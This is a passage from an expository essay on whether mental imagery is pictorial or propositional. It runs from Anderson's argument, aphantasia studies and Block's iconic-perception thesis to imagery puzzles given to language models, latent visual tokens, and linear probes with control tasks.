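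Other experiments tested whether people can discover something new in a mental image, as they can in a drawing. Chambers and Reisberg (1985) briefly showed people a figure that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. None could find the second animal in their mental image, but they could find it in their own drawing of that image. This suggests that the mental image came with an interpretation, much as a description would. But Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) found that people could sometimes recognise an unexpected figure after combining simple shapes in their imagination, a kind of task that researchers have since given to language models. Mental images therefore allow some reinterpretation, but less than drawings do.

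### Anderson's argument

The psychologist John Anderson doubted that more experiments of this kind could settle which format mental imagery uses. In *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), he pointed out that a theory can't predict behaviour from a format alone, because it must also specify a process that works on that format. A different format can produce the same behaviour if it is paired with a suitably different process.

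Suppose the mind stores an image I and a process P turns it by a small angle. Let f be a rule that translates every image into its own description in symbols, so that the reverse rule f⁻¹ recovers the image. A rival theory says that the mind stores only the description f(I). Its process, P′, translates the description back into an image, turns the image, and translates the result into a description:

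P′ = f P f⁻¹ (read from right to left)

Applying f P f⁻¹ to f(I) gives f(P(I)), which describes the turned image. Applying it twice gives f P f⁻¹ f P f⁻¹, which simplifies to f P P f⁻¹ because the f⁻¹ and f in the middle cancel. The same happens for any number of turns, so any answer that one could read off the image can also be read off the description.

The rival theory needs only a process with the same inputs and outputs as P′, and there may be a more direct one that does not use the image. If a description lists the corners of a shape as pairs of coordinates, a program can turn the shape by arithmetic, without any picture. A quarter-turn anticlockwise changes (x, y) to (−y, x), so a corner at (3, 1) moves to (−1, 3), and a similar formula covers a turn of 10 degrees. A program that makes one 10-degree turn every sixth of a second needs twelve turns, or two seconds, to cover 120 degrees.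 If the rest of the task takes one second, the total is three seconds, which fits Shepard and Metzler's line.

A program could cover all 120 degrees in a single calculation instead of twelve small steps, and a computer can also redraw a picture at a new angle in one operation. Both explanations of the straight line therefore depend on an assumption that the rotation happens in small steps.

Critics, including Pylyshyn, replied in 1979 that a rival account has to match the response times as well as the answers. If translating back and forth added half a second to each of the twelve steps, the turn would take eight seconds instead of two. This limits the argument, because some formats may not have a fast enough process. Anderson's weaker point still holds. Response times can count against a format combined with a particular process, but ruling out the format itself means ruling out every plausible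 process that could work on it. He thought that without decisive physiological evidence, psychologists could not establish whether a representation was pictorial or propositional.

### What brain imaging adds

Early visual cortex, at the back of the brain, contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring places. The map is distorted, but activity on it comes close to satisfying Fodor's Picture Principle, since each active patch represents part of what the whole pattern represents. If imagining something and seeing it produced similar patterns on this map, the map would be a physical candidate for Kosslyn's display.

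Kosslyn and colleagues (1995) scanned people while they closed their eyes and imagined objects at different sizes. The most active part of the early visual cortex shifted with the imagined size, in the direction that the map predicts. Tacit knowledge does not easily explain this, because few people know where in their brain a large object should produce activity. In later studies, researchers identified what people were imagining from the pattern of activity alone. *Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and reports that researchers have decoded the orientation of imagined stripes even where average activity did not rise.

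These results do not show that the brain uses the map's layout when it answers questions about an image, because information could be laid out like a map and retrieved in some other way. Kosslyn and colleagues (1999) disrupted early visual cortex with magnetic pulses, and people became slower at comparing sets of stripes, whether they saw the stripes or imagined them. This is good evidence that the area contributes to the task, but it doesn't show that distances within the area represent distances in the image. However, some people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex report vivid imagery, so an intact map may not be necessary for everyone.

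Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) nevertheless considered the evidence strong enough to end the imagery debate. Some defenders of symbols now accept part of Kosslyn's case. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum defend the language of thought but agree that at least some of the representations used in mental rotation and scanning seem to be iconic.

### People without voluntary imagery

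People with aphantasia cannot form visual images at will, and many have never been able to. If they can do the tasks that people were thought to do using images, then either those tasks do not require images or people with aphantasia have images without experiencing them.

Keogh and Pearson (2018) tested whether people with aphantasia lack mental images or have ordinary ones and just describe them differently. They showed a different pattern to each eye, which makes people see one pattern at a time. Most people are more likely to see a pattern if they have just imagined it, but people with aphantasia showed no such effect. Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) asked people to draw photographs of rooms from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour than others, but placed the objects just as accurately. If people remembered a room as a single picture, they should not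 lose so much detail while keeping the layout, so this result suggests that people store spatial layout separately from what objects look like.

People with aphantasia can also do mental rotation. Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) found that they were slower but more accurate than other people, and linked the difference to the strategies they used.

In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (2025), Chang and colleagues used brain imaging of early visual cortex to identify which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. A decoder trained on activity during seeing also worked on activity during imagining for people with ordinary imagery, but not for people with aphantasia. This suggests that the visual cortex of people with aphantasia held the information in a form less like the one used in seeing.

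Tian and colleagues scanned 39 people, some with imagery and some without. In each trial, participants saw two pictures in turn, then a number indicating which one to visualise. When a test picture appeared, they had to say whether it was exactly the same picture, so remembering only the name of the object was not enough. The two groups did not differ reliably in accuracy or speed.

The researchers then compared brain activity with CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with captions. One half of CLIP processes images and the other processes text, and the two group things differently. For example, a crab and a sailboat are closer together in the image half than in the text half. The researchers measured how differently each brain region responded to each pair of objects, then tested whether those differences matched the differences in one half of CLIP after controlling for the other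 half. Several regions matched the text half in both groups. A region where the left occipital and temporal lobes meet matched the image half only in people with imagery.

That group difference appeared while people were looking at the pictures. It was not significant in the imagery phase, but among people with ordinary imagery, those with more vivid images showed a closer match to the later layers of the image half (correlation 0.51). The results therefore connect imagery with knowledge of how things look, although the evidence from the imagery phase is weaker.

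The study distinguishes between similarities learned from images and similarities learned from text, which is closer to a difference in content than in format. Both halves of CLIP turn their input into lists of numbers, and the comparison used only the similarities between those lists. As the earlier example of word-sharing descriptions showed, a set of similarities can fit either pictures or symbols. The results therefore do not show that one region contains pictures and others contain sentences.

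Pylyshyn's supporters can take the two groups' equal performance as a sign that the experience of picturing something contributes little to the task. Kosslyn's supporters can reply that people without imagery do the task differently, as the rotation results suggest. Anderson's argument supports this reply, since different formats can produce equal performance. A third possibility is that these people have images but are not conscious of them. *Aphantasia as Imagery Blindsight* (2025), by the philosopher Ned Block and others, compares the condition to blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they say they cannot see. Chang's decoding partly fits this idea, but if the images were unconscious, the brain activity Chang found should have looked more like that of seeing.

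### Is perception itself image-like?

Kosslyn's theory assumes that vision has an image-like format that imagery can also use. Block defends that assumption in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), arguing that perception is always iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional, while thought need not be any of these. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an iconic representation in Block's sense has states that vary by degrees and mirror something else that varies by degrees, as the height of mercury in a thermometer mirrors temperature. This definition differs slightly from Fodor's Picture Principle.

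Block argues that perception is nonpropositional because nobody can see something as "not red" or as "red or green". He argues that it is nonconceptual partly on the basis of evidence from infants. If a red object passes behind a screen and a green one comes out, babies under about eleven months often show no surprise, though they look longer if the shape changes. Yet the same babies look straight at a red disc on a green background. Block concludes that they see colours without using colour concepts. The philosopher Jacob Beck, who wrote the review, accepts this but points out that babies might have colour concepts and not use them to keep track of objects. After two or three training sessions, they do notice the change of colour.

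Block's evidence that people perceive objects iconically comes largely from apparent motion, the illusion of movement created by a series of still pictures. His *Let's Get Rid of the Concept of an Object File* (2023) describes an experiment by Nakayama and colleagues in which a white bar alternated with a bar in another position, turned by 90 degrees. People saw one bar move and rotate smoothly, through angles that never appeared on the screen. The rotation disappeared when the researchers changed the depth cues so that the bars no longer looked like separate objects, even though the outlines stayed the same. So the smooth change seems to belong to the perception of objects and not just of outlines. The philosopher E. J. Green replied that any theory would have to predict this motion. Block answers that one would expect intermediate angles from an analog system, but that they would be surprising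 if the visual system went from one symbol to another. Anderson's argument applies here too, since a list of coordinates can also pass through intermediate values.

### Object files and separate symbols

The main evidence against Block comes from object files, representations that keep track of a thing as it moves and store information about it. In one experiment, the words "apple" and "bread" appear in two boxes on a screen. The words vanish and the empty boxes move for a second and a half. Then a picture appears in one box, and the participant names it as quickly as possible. People name an apple faster if they have just read "apple" in either box, and faster still if the picture appears in the box that held the word. The mind must have linked the information to that box and kept the link as the box moved to produce this extra benefit.

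A printed word looks nothing like an apple, so the information can't be an image of the word alone. Similar benefits occur between "bread" and "BREAD", and between a picture of a telephone and a ringing sound. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues add that associated words such as "bread" and "butter" produce no such benefit, so loose association does not explain the effect. They think object files contain a symbol for the individual and separate symbols for its properties.

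Memory errors can test whether the properties are separate. Suppose people remember an object's colour 70% of the time and its orientation 70% of the time. If one vehicle carries both, as a cell did in the coloured grid, people should keep or lose them together, and get both right about 70% of the time. If separate vehicles carry them, and each survives or fails independently, people should get both right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. In experiments on visual memory, people lose colour and orientation largely independently. They can also forget whether a book was open or closed while remembering its colour.

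Forgetting one feature of an object while remembering another is not decisive evidence for symbols, because a colour photograph that fades to grey also keeps its shapes. Swaps, in which people remember the right features but attach them to the wrong objects, are harder to explain with pictures. People sometimes make this error in memory tasks, and when they track moving objects, they can transfer a feature from one object to another as the two pass close together. A mind that stored each property under its own symbol could make this error by changing which symbol goes with which object.

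Block accepts most of these findings but denies that they are about perception. In the experiment with boxes, people see only empty boxes during the delay, and the benefit can survive an eight-second delay. The visual trace left by a brief display lasts only a few hundred milliseconds. A second, more fragile visual memory lasts at most four or five seconds, and new images easily overwrite it. That leaves working memory, which holds information for use in thinking, to explain the benefit. Block thinks working memory puts remnants of perception in a "cognitive envelope" of concepts, and that the symbols are part of the envelope.

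Working memory appears to change what it takes from vision. Kwak and Curtis asked people to remember either the angle of a striped patch or the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving. Brain activity while they held this in memory was so similar for the two tasks that a decoder trained on one worked on the other. When Kwak and Curtis converted the activity into a picture, both tasks produced a single stripe, even though the dots had contained no stripe.

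Quilty-Dunn (2023), in *Remnants of Perception*, replies that visual working memory often keeps what perception produces without changing its format. Vision needs such a store to connect information from before and after an eye movement. Block agrees that working memory is not iconic, so if it often keeps the format of what perception produces, then perception is not entirely iconic either. The experiment with stripes and dots shows that working memory can transform its contents, but not that it always does.

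Block's reply works best against the experiments with empty boxes. It is less convincing for tracking, where people can follow a visible object even when its colour changes or they lose track of its features altogether. Block notes that tracking also involves working memory, but because the object stays in view, the delay does not show that perception has finished.

### Beck's objection

Beck also has a more general objection, which doesn't depend on object files. If iconic representation means that one thing that comes in degrees mirrors another, it can't represent anything that doesn't come in degrees. Brightness, distance and duration come in degrees, but people also seem to see that a cup is inside a box, that something is a face, or that one event caused another. A cup may be near the edge of a box, but "inside" is not a point on a scale in the way that 20 degrees is. Block could reply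 that faces vary along many dimensions, so one face can be more like another than a third is. Beck answers that similarity between faces comes in degrees but the category "face" does not, and that concepts in thought have similarity structures too. Steven Gross independently made a very similar objection.

Beck's *Between Perception and Thought* describes cognition that does not need a sentence-like format. Long-tailed hummingbirds fly more than half a kilometre to find nectar, and have to judge when a flower they emptied will be worth another visit. If a flower refills at two units an hour, it will hold six units after three hours, and the bird could estimate this by combining an inner magnitude for the rate with one for the time. This is not perception, because the flower is out of sight. Mental imagery also happens without a stimulus. Beck concludes that format might separate propositional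 thought from everything simpler, but does not separate perception from cognition as a whole. Green's *The Perception–Cognition Border* (2023) raises objections to a format-based border from both perception and cognition. Finding an image-like representation in a system therefore does not show that the system is perceiving, nor does finding a symbol-like one show that it is thinking.

### Contours that have parts and form wholes

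In *Contours of Vision*, Lande uses a detailed account of how people see the edges of objects to argue that a representation with separate constituents need not be like a sentence. Both sides in the debate about object files tend to assume that it must be.

He begins with a test of separability devised by the psychologist Wendell Garner. People see a display with one line at the top and another at the bottom, each in one of four orientations, and must say whether the top line is vertical. In the baseline condition the bottom line never changes, so there are four possible displays. In the other condition it varies too, so there are sixteen. This extra variation should make people slower and less accurate if the visual system gives each whole display a single label, but not if it represents the lines separately, because people can then ignore the bottom one. People do treat the lines fairly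 independently in some displays, but when the lines are small and tightly packed, their responses suggest that they see a texture instead.

Perception can also separate the features of a single line. Changing a line's orientation has little effect on how well people judge its position. And someone who glances at a black vertical line above a white tilted one may see a white vertical line above a black tilted one. They see the right colours and orientations but pair them wrongly. These errors resemble the swaps in memory, but they are harder to attribute to working memory because people are reporting what they have just seen.

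Short segments then join into longer edges. Researchers have tested this by showing people screens full of small striped patches. Most of the patches point in random directions, but a few line up along a curve. People can find the curve only if neighbouring patches along it are close enough together and the angle between them is small enough. A simplified rule might join two neighbouring segments if their directions differ by no more than 30 degrees. Three segments in a row, at 0, 25 and 50 degrees, would then form one edge. The first and last differ by 50 degrees, so without the middle segment they would not join and would look like parts of different things.

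Gestalt psychologists took such effects to show that a percept is something other than the sum of its parts. This sense of "holistic" differs from the one that applied to the coloured grid, where a single vehicle carried several properties. Lande shows that Gestalt effects are compatible with compositional representation. In his account, joining segments represents them as belonging to the same edge, which none of them represents alone. The visual system does not need a separate symbol for "belongs to", because the way it joins the segments carries that meaning. The parts and the way they combine therefore still determine what the whole represents.

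Contour representations have separate constituents for orientation and position, which makes them unlike pictures as Fodor described them. They are not much like sentences either, because similar orientations have similar representations, and the order of the segments in the representation matches their order along the edge. The rule for joining segment representations also depends on the shapes of the segments. Grammar lets a speaker combine "John" with "is tall" or "is short" equally well, whereas the visual system joins two segments only if they could plausibly continue each other. Lande compares contour representations to maps and diagrams for these reasons. They also resemble the coloured grid, because according to Lande the separate representations of a segment's orientation and position cannot occur alone. The visual system therefore cannot represent a segment as tilted without also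 representing its position.

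## Imagery tasks given to language models

Language models learn mostly from text. If one can solve a problem that seems to require picturing something, perhaps people don't need mental images to solve it either. Researchers have tested this with a task from the imagery debate, and some have built models meant to form a kind of mental image as they reason.

### The umbrella task

In one mental imagery puzzle, a person imagines a capital D, rotates it 90 degrees to the left, and attaches a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, used such puzzles to answer Chambers and Reisberg, whose participants could not find the second animal in a mental image of the duck-rabbit. If a mental image only recorded how someone had interpreted a figure, nobody who imagined the two letters should be able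 to discover the umbrella.

To test whether people could guess the answer from the instructions, one experiment had twelve students guess after every step. Nobody named the final object after the first step, and only three of the 72 guesses after the second step were right. The students later drew what they had imagined. They had named the object 48% of the time when their drawing was correct, but only once when it was clearly wrong.

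The umbrella was an unusually easy case. Of the eleven students who assembled it correctly, ten recognised it, while none of those who correctly assembled a yield sign or a clock face recognised what they had made. Slezak also questions the researchers' conclusion on methodological grounds in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*.

The conclusion that mental images contain geometrical information which people can interpret afresh does not imply that the images are pictures. As Anderson's argument implies, a program could reach the same answers from a list of coordinates. Suppose the straight stroke of the D runs from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and its curve reaches furthest at (1, 1). After a quarter-turn to the left, the stroke lies flat from (0, 0) to (−2, 0), and the top of the curve is at (−1, 1), directly above the stroke's midpoint, (−1, 0), where the J hangs. The program now has a dome with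 a flat base and a hooked stick below it, and needs only a description of umbrellas to name the result.

### Sixty figures for people and models

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave 60 of these puzzles to people and language models. They adapted 12 from the original study and invented the other 48, so that models could not have learned the answers in training. In one new puzzle, two lowercase o's touch side by side, a third sits on top of them and a v touches the bottom. "Ice cream", "balloons" and "flower bouquet" are all reasonable answers. In one of the hardest puzzles, an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D form a computer mouse.

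A hundred people each listened to recorded instructions for 15 puzzles and answered without drawing anything, while the models received the instructions as text. Another 376 people then rated how well each answer described a picture of the intended figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, so McCarty and Morales also rated every answer. The final score was the average of the raters' mean and McCarty and Morales's mean, so half of it came from two people who knew the intended answers. Because the scale starts at 1, a mean of 1.58 is close to complete failure.

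| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro preview (November 2025) | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (August 2025) | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro (June 2025) | 3.31 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3 with generated images | 2.77 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 2.65 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro scored reliably higher than people. McCarty and Morales report the same for o3, but its p-value of 0.0067 is above the threshold of 0.0028 they set to correct for 18 comparisons. None of the four open-weight models reached the human average, and the researchers were not sure why. All the models tested date from 2025, so their scores may be a poor guide to what newer models can do.

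Memorised answers probably do not explain the high scores. Most of the puzzles were new, and no model solved all 12 of the old ones, whose answers might have been in its training data.

GPT-5 did much better when it reasoned more. OpenAI lets users choose how much text a model writes for itself before it answers, and GPT-5's mean was 3.35 at the highest setting, 2.97 at medium, 2.53 at low and 2.04 at minimal, although the difference between high and medium was not significant. When o3 had to generate an image at the first step and modify it at each later one, its mean fell from 3.13 to 2.77. The same requirement did not significantly change the results of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were already doing badly.

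Gemini 3 Pro does better than people on some imagery tasks but worse on others. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on Hyperphantasia, a set of visual puzzles that involve completing a figure or extending a path. On the hardest level, people averaged 84% and Gemini 3 Pro 58%. The model almost matched people at completing calculator-style digits (96% against 100%), but at extending a straight path it scored 43% against 89%, where guessing would give 25%. Perhaps it does better with digits and letters because their standard shapes are easy to describe, whereas the exact course of a path is hard to put into words. However, these puzzles start from a picture, so the model may simply have misread some of them.

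### Three explanations

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations of how models solve the letter puzzles. The purely propositional explanation is that a model has learned what things look like from text alone and works out each figure in a symbol-like format. A second explanation is that a model has gained visual knowledge from training on images but still uses it in a symbol-like format. The pictorial explanation is that the model forms something like an internal image and recognises what the image shows.

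The purely propositional explanation applies only to models that have never trained on images, so it can't account for the best scores, which came from models that accept images as input (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3). Qwen 3 VL, which has visual training, scored higher than the text-only Qwen 3, but the difference was not significant and both did badly. A text-only model that outperformed people would be much better evidence that text is enough for these tasks.

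McCarty and Morales take the benefit of longer reasoning as a sign that the models use language to solve the tasks. But every extra token also gives the network another round of computation, which could update an image-like state just as well as a symbol-like one. The drop in o3's score when it used generated images is also hard to interpret, because image generators often put parts in the wrong places. A person with excellent mental imagery would probably do worse if she had to work from someone else's bad drawings.

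They doubt the pictorial explanation because models that generate images have trouble combining parts as instructed. A model might avoid this problem by working out that the letters make an umbrella and then picturing an ordinary umbrella, but then the picture would not explain how it found the answer. This is a reasonable argument against detailed internal pictures, but a weaker one against a rough layout, which might be all the task requires.

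McCarty and Morales suggest that the task may depend more on spatial imagery, which concerns where things are, than on imagery of how objects look. This would fit with the fact that one participant with aphantasia came fifth out of 100, and with evidence that models can learn spatial layouts from text. The coordinates of the rotated D are a spatial representation, but they are hard to classify as either picture or sentence because each number is a separate item, yet similar figures have similar numbers.

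### From words to a format

Both the models and the people took in words and produced words, which does not show that the people thought in sentences. Evidence that models use a symbol-like format therefore has to come from how they learn and compute, rather than from their verbal input and output.

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues more generally that language models think in language. He points out that only AI systems with extensive training on language can reason well across many subjects, and attributes this to how much detail language leaves out. All of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5. With less detail to track, a system can draw inferences more easily.

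A model that writes out its reasoning seems to use language in this way, and GPT-5's low score with minimal reasoning suggests that the written steps matter a great deal. But before the model can write "the flat side is now at the bottom", it has to use its activations to work out where the flat side is. McCarty and Morales scored the answers but did not examine the activations. They cite evidence that language models lose pictorial detail in their early layers, but that evidence concerns pictures given as input. A model could still build a layout from a description.

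### Visual tokens inside the model

Ordinarily, a language model turns its final activation into a word and then reads that word as its next input. *Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Mirage, a system built from an existing vision-language model. Mirage can instead produce a special marker and feed its activations directly back in for several steps before returning to words. These activations are called latent visual tokens because the model never turns them into words or pixels.

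Training begins with helper images, such as a maze with the correct route drawn in red arrows. The model's image-processing layers convert each helper image into one activation vector per patch, and averaging reduces these to a few vectors. The model learns to produce similar vectors partway through its written reasoning. In a second stage, training rewards only the right text, so the model's vectors no longer have to resemble those from the helper images.

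Yang and colleagues compared Mirage with the same model trained on text alone. When both wrote out their reasoning, Mirage solved 58% of maze-planning problems and the text-only version solved 47%. When both gave only an answer, Mirage solved 76% and the text-only version 72%. MVoT, a different kind of model that generates actual pictures as it reasons, solved 11%. Something in Mirage's training clearly helped, but these comparisons don't show that the model used its latent tokens as images.

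Li and colleagues tested this by changing the tokens while the model ran. Mirage normally scored 77.0% on their set of maze problems. It scored 77.2% when they replaced every latent token with the same fixed vector, and 76.2% when they used random noise. Only values close to zero lowered the score substantially, to 35.5%, because they made the model repeat itself. Monet, another model with latent tokens, also performed about as well when one fixed vector replaced them all. A mental image of one maze should be of little use in another, so if the tokens worked as images, replacing them all with the same vector should have lowered the score more.

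The researchers then trained a model on written descriptions of the helper images. It scored 85.9% on one visual search test, compared with 83.3% for Monet. When another model rewrote the descriptions to point to a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 22.5%. The drop shows that the model uses its descriptions, but the result can't be fairly compared with those for the latent tokens, because false information is likely to do more harm than noise.

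Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, made a fairer comparison by altering latent tokens and written reasoning in the same ways. In four models, they removed the tokens or text, replaced them with those from another problem, or shuffled their order. In most cases, altering the text reduced the model's likelihood of giving its original answer considerably more than altering the latent tokens did. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) likewise reports that four models largely keep their accuracy when given uninformative latent tokens.

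Latent tokens can improve a model's performance even if they contain no useful information. Luo and colleagues point out that the tokens give the model extra steps of computation, impose a structure on its reasoning, and may change which parts of the input image it attends to. The markers around the tokens might also affect performance, so *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tests them separately from the tokens' contents.

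Training can make models rely on latent tokens. Luo and colleagues penalised a model whenever it made the same predictions with and without them. Interfering with the tokens then changed 29–37% of its answers, up from 15–17%, and reduced accuracy by as much as 9 percentage points. Average accuracy across nine tests rose from 59.7% to 62.4%. Most of the model's improvement came earlier, when learning to use latent tokens raised its accuracy from 48.9% to 59.7%, although the tokens still made little difference to its answers at that stage. The earlier training included examples from some of the tests, which probably explains much of that earlier gain.

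Another way to make a model use the tokens is to give it access to the input image only through them. In *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025), a model trained under this restriction scored 70.5% when tested under it. A model with the same number of extra tokens but trained without the restriction scored 43.4% on the same test, no better than guessing. The first model's tokens must therefore have carried information about the image.

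Latent tokens could carry information about an image without being image-like, as a written description or a list of coordinates can. To show that they are image-like, researchers would need to find that parts of the tokens represent parts of the scene. For a maze, they could change one part of the latent tokens and check whether the model behaves as if an obstacle had moved in the matching part of the maze and nothing else had changed. Mirage's first stage of training might encourage this kind of correspondence, if each vector the model learns to copy averages a group of neighbouring patches. The second stage removes that pressure, since any latent tokens that lead to the right text are acceptable.

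## What probes read out of activations

To find out whether part of an activation corresponds to part of a scene, researchers usually read the activation with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Probes can recover many properties, including where objects are in a picture and where cities are on a map. These results are good evidence of what information activations contain, but much weaker evidence of its format or of whether the network uses it.

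### How a linear probe works

For an activation h, a probe that chooses between several answers computes

softmax(Ah + b)

The table A has one row of weights for each answer, and b has one number for each answer. The probe scores an answer by taking the dot product of h with that answer's row and adding that answer's number from b. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

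In the earlier two-number example, the direction for red was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a probe uses that direction as its row for "red", adds an extra number of −1, and always gives "not red" a score of 0. The red activation (2, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the probability of red is e / (e + 1), or 73%. The activation (4, −3) scores 0 − 1 = −1, so its probability of red is 27%.

Training fits A and b to labelled examples and leaves the network's own weights unchanged. For a continuous property such as latitude, the probe leaves out the softmax and predicts a number. Researchers then test the probe on examples it was not trained on. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can split almost any 4,097 examples into two groups, whatever their labels, so a perfect score on a small training set is not evidence that the activations represent the property.

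### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy, even on held-out examples, may come more from what the probe learned in training than from what the network represents. If a probe can identify the word "cat" from an activation, it can memorise that "cat" is a noun and label the word correctly in new sentences, using only the word's identity from the network.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise tags. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. They also made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo's training did not involve these random tags, so a probe could learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

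| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The difference between the two scores is called selectivity. The probe with 1,000 hidden units was barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it also learned most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo had learned. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

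Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are unlike real language and reward pure memorising, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The random tags may be easy to learn because the activations make each word easy to recognise, not because the probe is powerful. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how much more information someone who has the activations would need to recover the labels. A probe that has to memorise a long list does badly on this measure even if it is accurate.

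Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising how early an activation came. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of their main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that a representation encodes the property. That is a reasonable conclusion about content, provided the control covers the available shortcuts.

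### Turning activations back into pictures

If activations keep picture-like detail, it should be possible to rebuild the picture from them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) started with noise and adjusted its pixels until an image classifier's activation closely matched the one for a given photograph. The results were almost photographic for the classifier's early layers and much vaguer for the deeper ones. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained a second network to turn activations into images, and recovered colours and the rough arrangement of objects even from the classifier's top layers. Classifying a photograph of a dog does not require information about the dog's position, yet some of that information survives, so the abstraction Buckner described evidently leaves quite a lot of "nuisance variation" in place.

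More recent encoders retain finer detail. Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to rebuild images from the outputs of several existing, unmodified vision encoders, including some trained to match images with text. The rebuilt images were about as faithful as those from a standard compressor made for image generators.

A decoder is a powerful probe that can supply detail the activation lacks. One trained on thousands of beach images can add plausible sand to a new beach. Faithful reconstruction of unusual details is therefore better evidence of what the activation contains than a realistic image is. By Anderson's argument, even a perfect reconstruction would not show whether the activation's format is image-like or symbol-like.

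### Position, pose and viewpoint

Probes for position and pose recover less than a whole picture, so it is easier to tell what the activation contributed. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) found that position, size and pose were easier to decode from later stages than from earlier ones, both in the visual system of monkeys and in a network trained to recognise objects. They were testing whether such information fades as a visual system becomes better at recognising objects.

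Current encoders make some of these properties much easier to read than others. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) made images of two overlaid sets of points, one blue and one red, where the red set was a shifted, resized or rotated copy of the blue one. They trained linear probes on five vision encoders to predict the direction of the change. The probes were 97–100% accurate for shifts and changes of size, but only 57–78% accurate for rotations. The high accuracy for shifts and changes of size shows that the unusual images alone do not explain the lower accuracy for rotations.

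Those rotations were in the plane of the picture. El Banani and colleagues (2024) studied changes in viewpoint, where a solid object is seen from different sides, by comparing activations for the same physical point in two photographs. In several leading encoders, the activations matched well when the camera had moved a little and much less well when it had moved a lot. The encoders also carried information about the depth and slant of visible surfaces. Their activations look more like a record of how a scene appears from one place than a model of the scene itself.

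A probe could recover the viewing angle just as well from an activation that had a fixed component for a cup and a separate one for "seen from the left" as from an activation that blended them. Decoding the angle therefore does not show that a representation is perspectival.

### Places and dates in models trained on text

Probes also find spatial information in models trained only on text. In the best-known example, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the Llama 2 language models the names of places, people, artworks and news events. Linear probes on the activations predicted the latitude and longitude of the places and the dates of the rest quite accurately. Popular commentators took this as a sign that the models contained a map of the world, and critics replied that it was only a correlation.

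Some of that correlation is present in very simple statistics. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) estimated the distances between American cities from how their names occur together in newspapers. Some of the correlation may also come from the probes themselves. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of the probes' training data, the probes tended to put its cities in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. The researchers suggested that the models had learned some spatial structure, while the probes had memorised how to convert that structure into latitude and longitude.

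Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models use information about location. They changed the activations that carried this information in two older models, which affected both next-word prediction and a task that depended on geography. This answers the objection that probes show only correlation, at least for those models. It does not show that the information takes the form of a map, because a probe would do just as well on a list of every city's coordinates.

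### From the vision encoder into the language model

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each, and an adapter converts these activations for use by a language model. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) studied how three such models process the positions of points on simple scatter plots. Each point had its own combination of shape and colour, so they could ask a model for the coordinates of the red square, for instance, and train a probe to predict the same coordinates from the model's activations.

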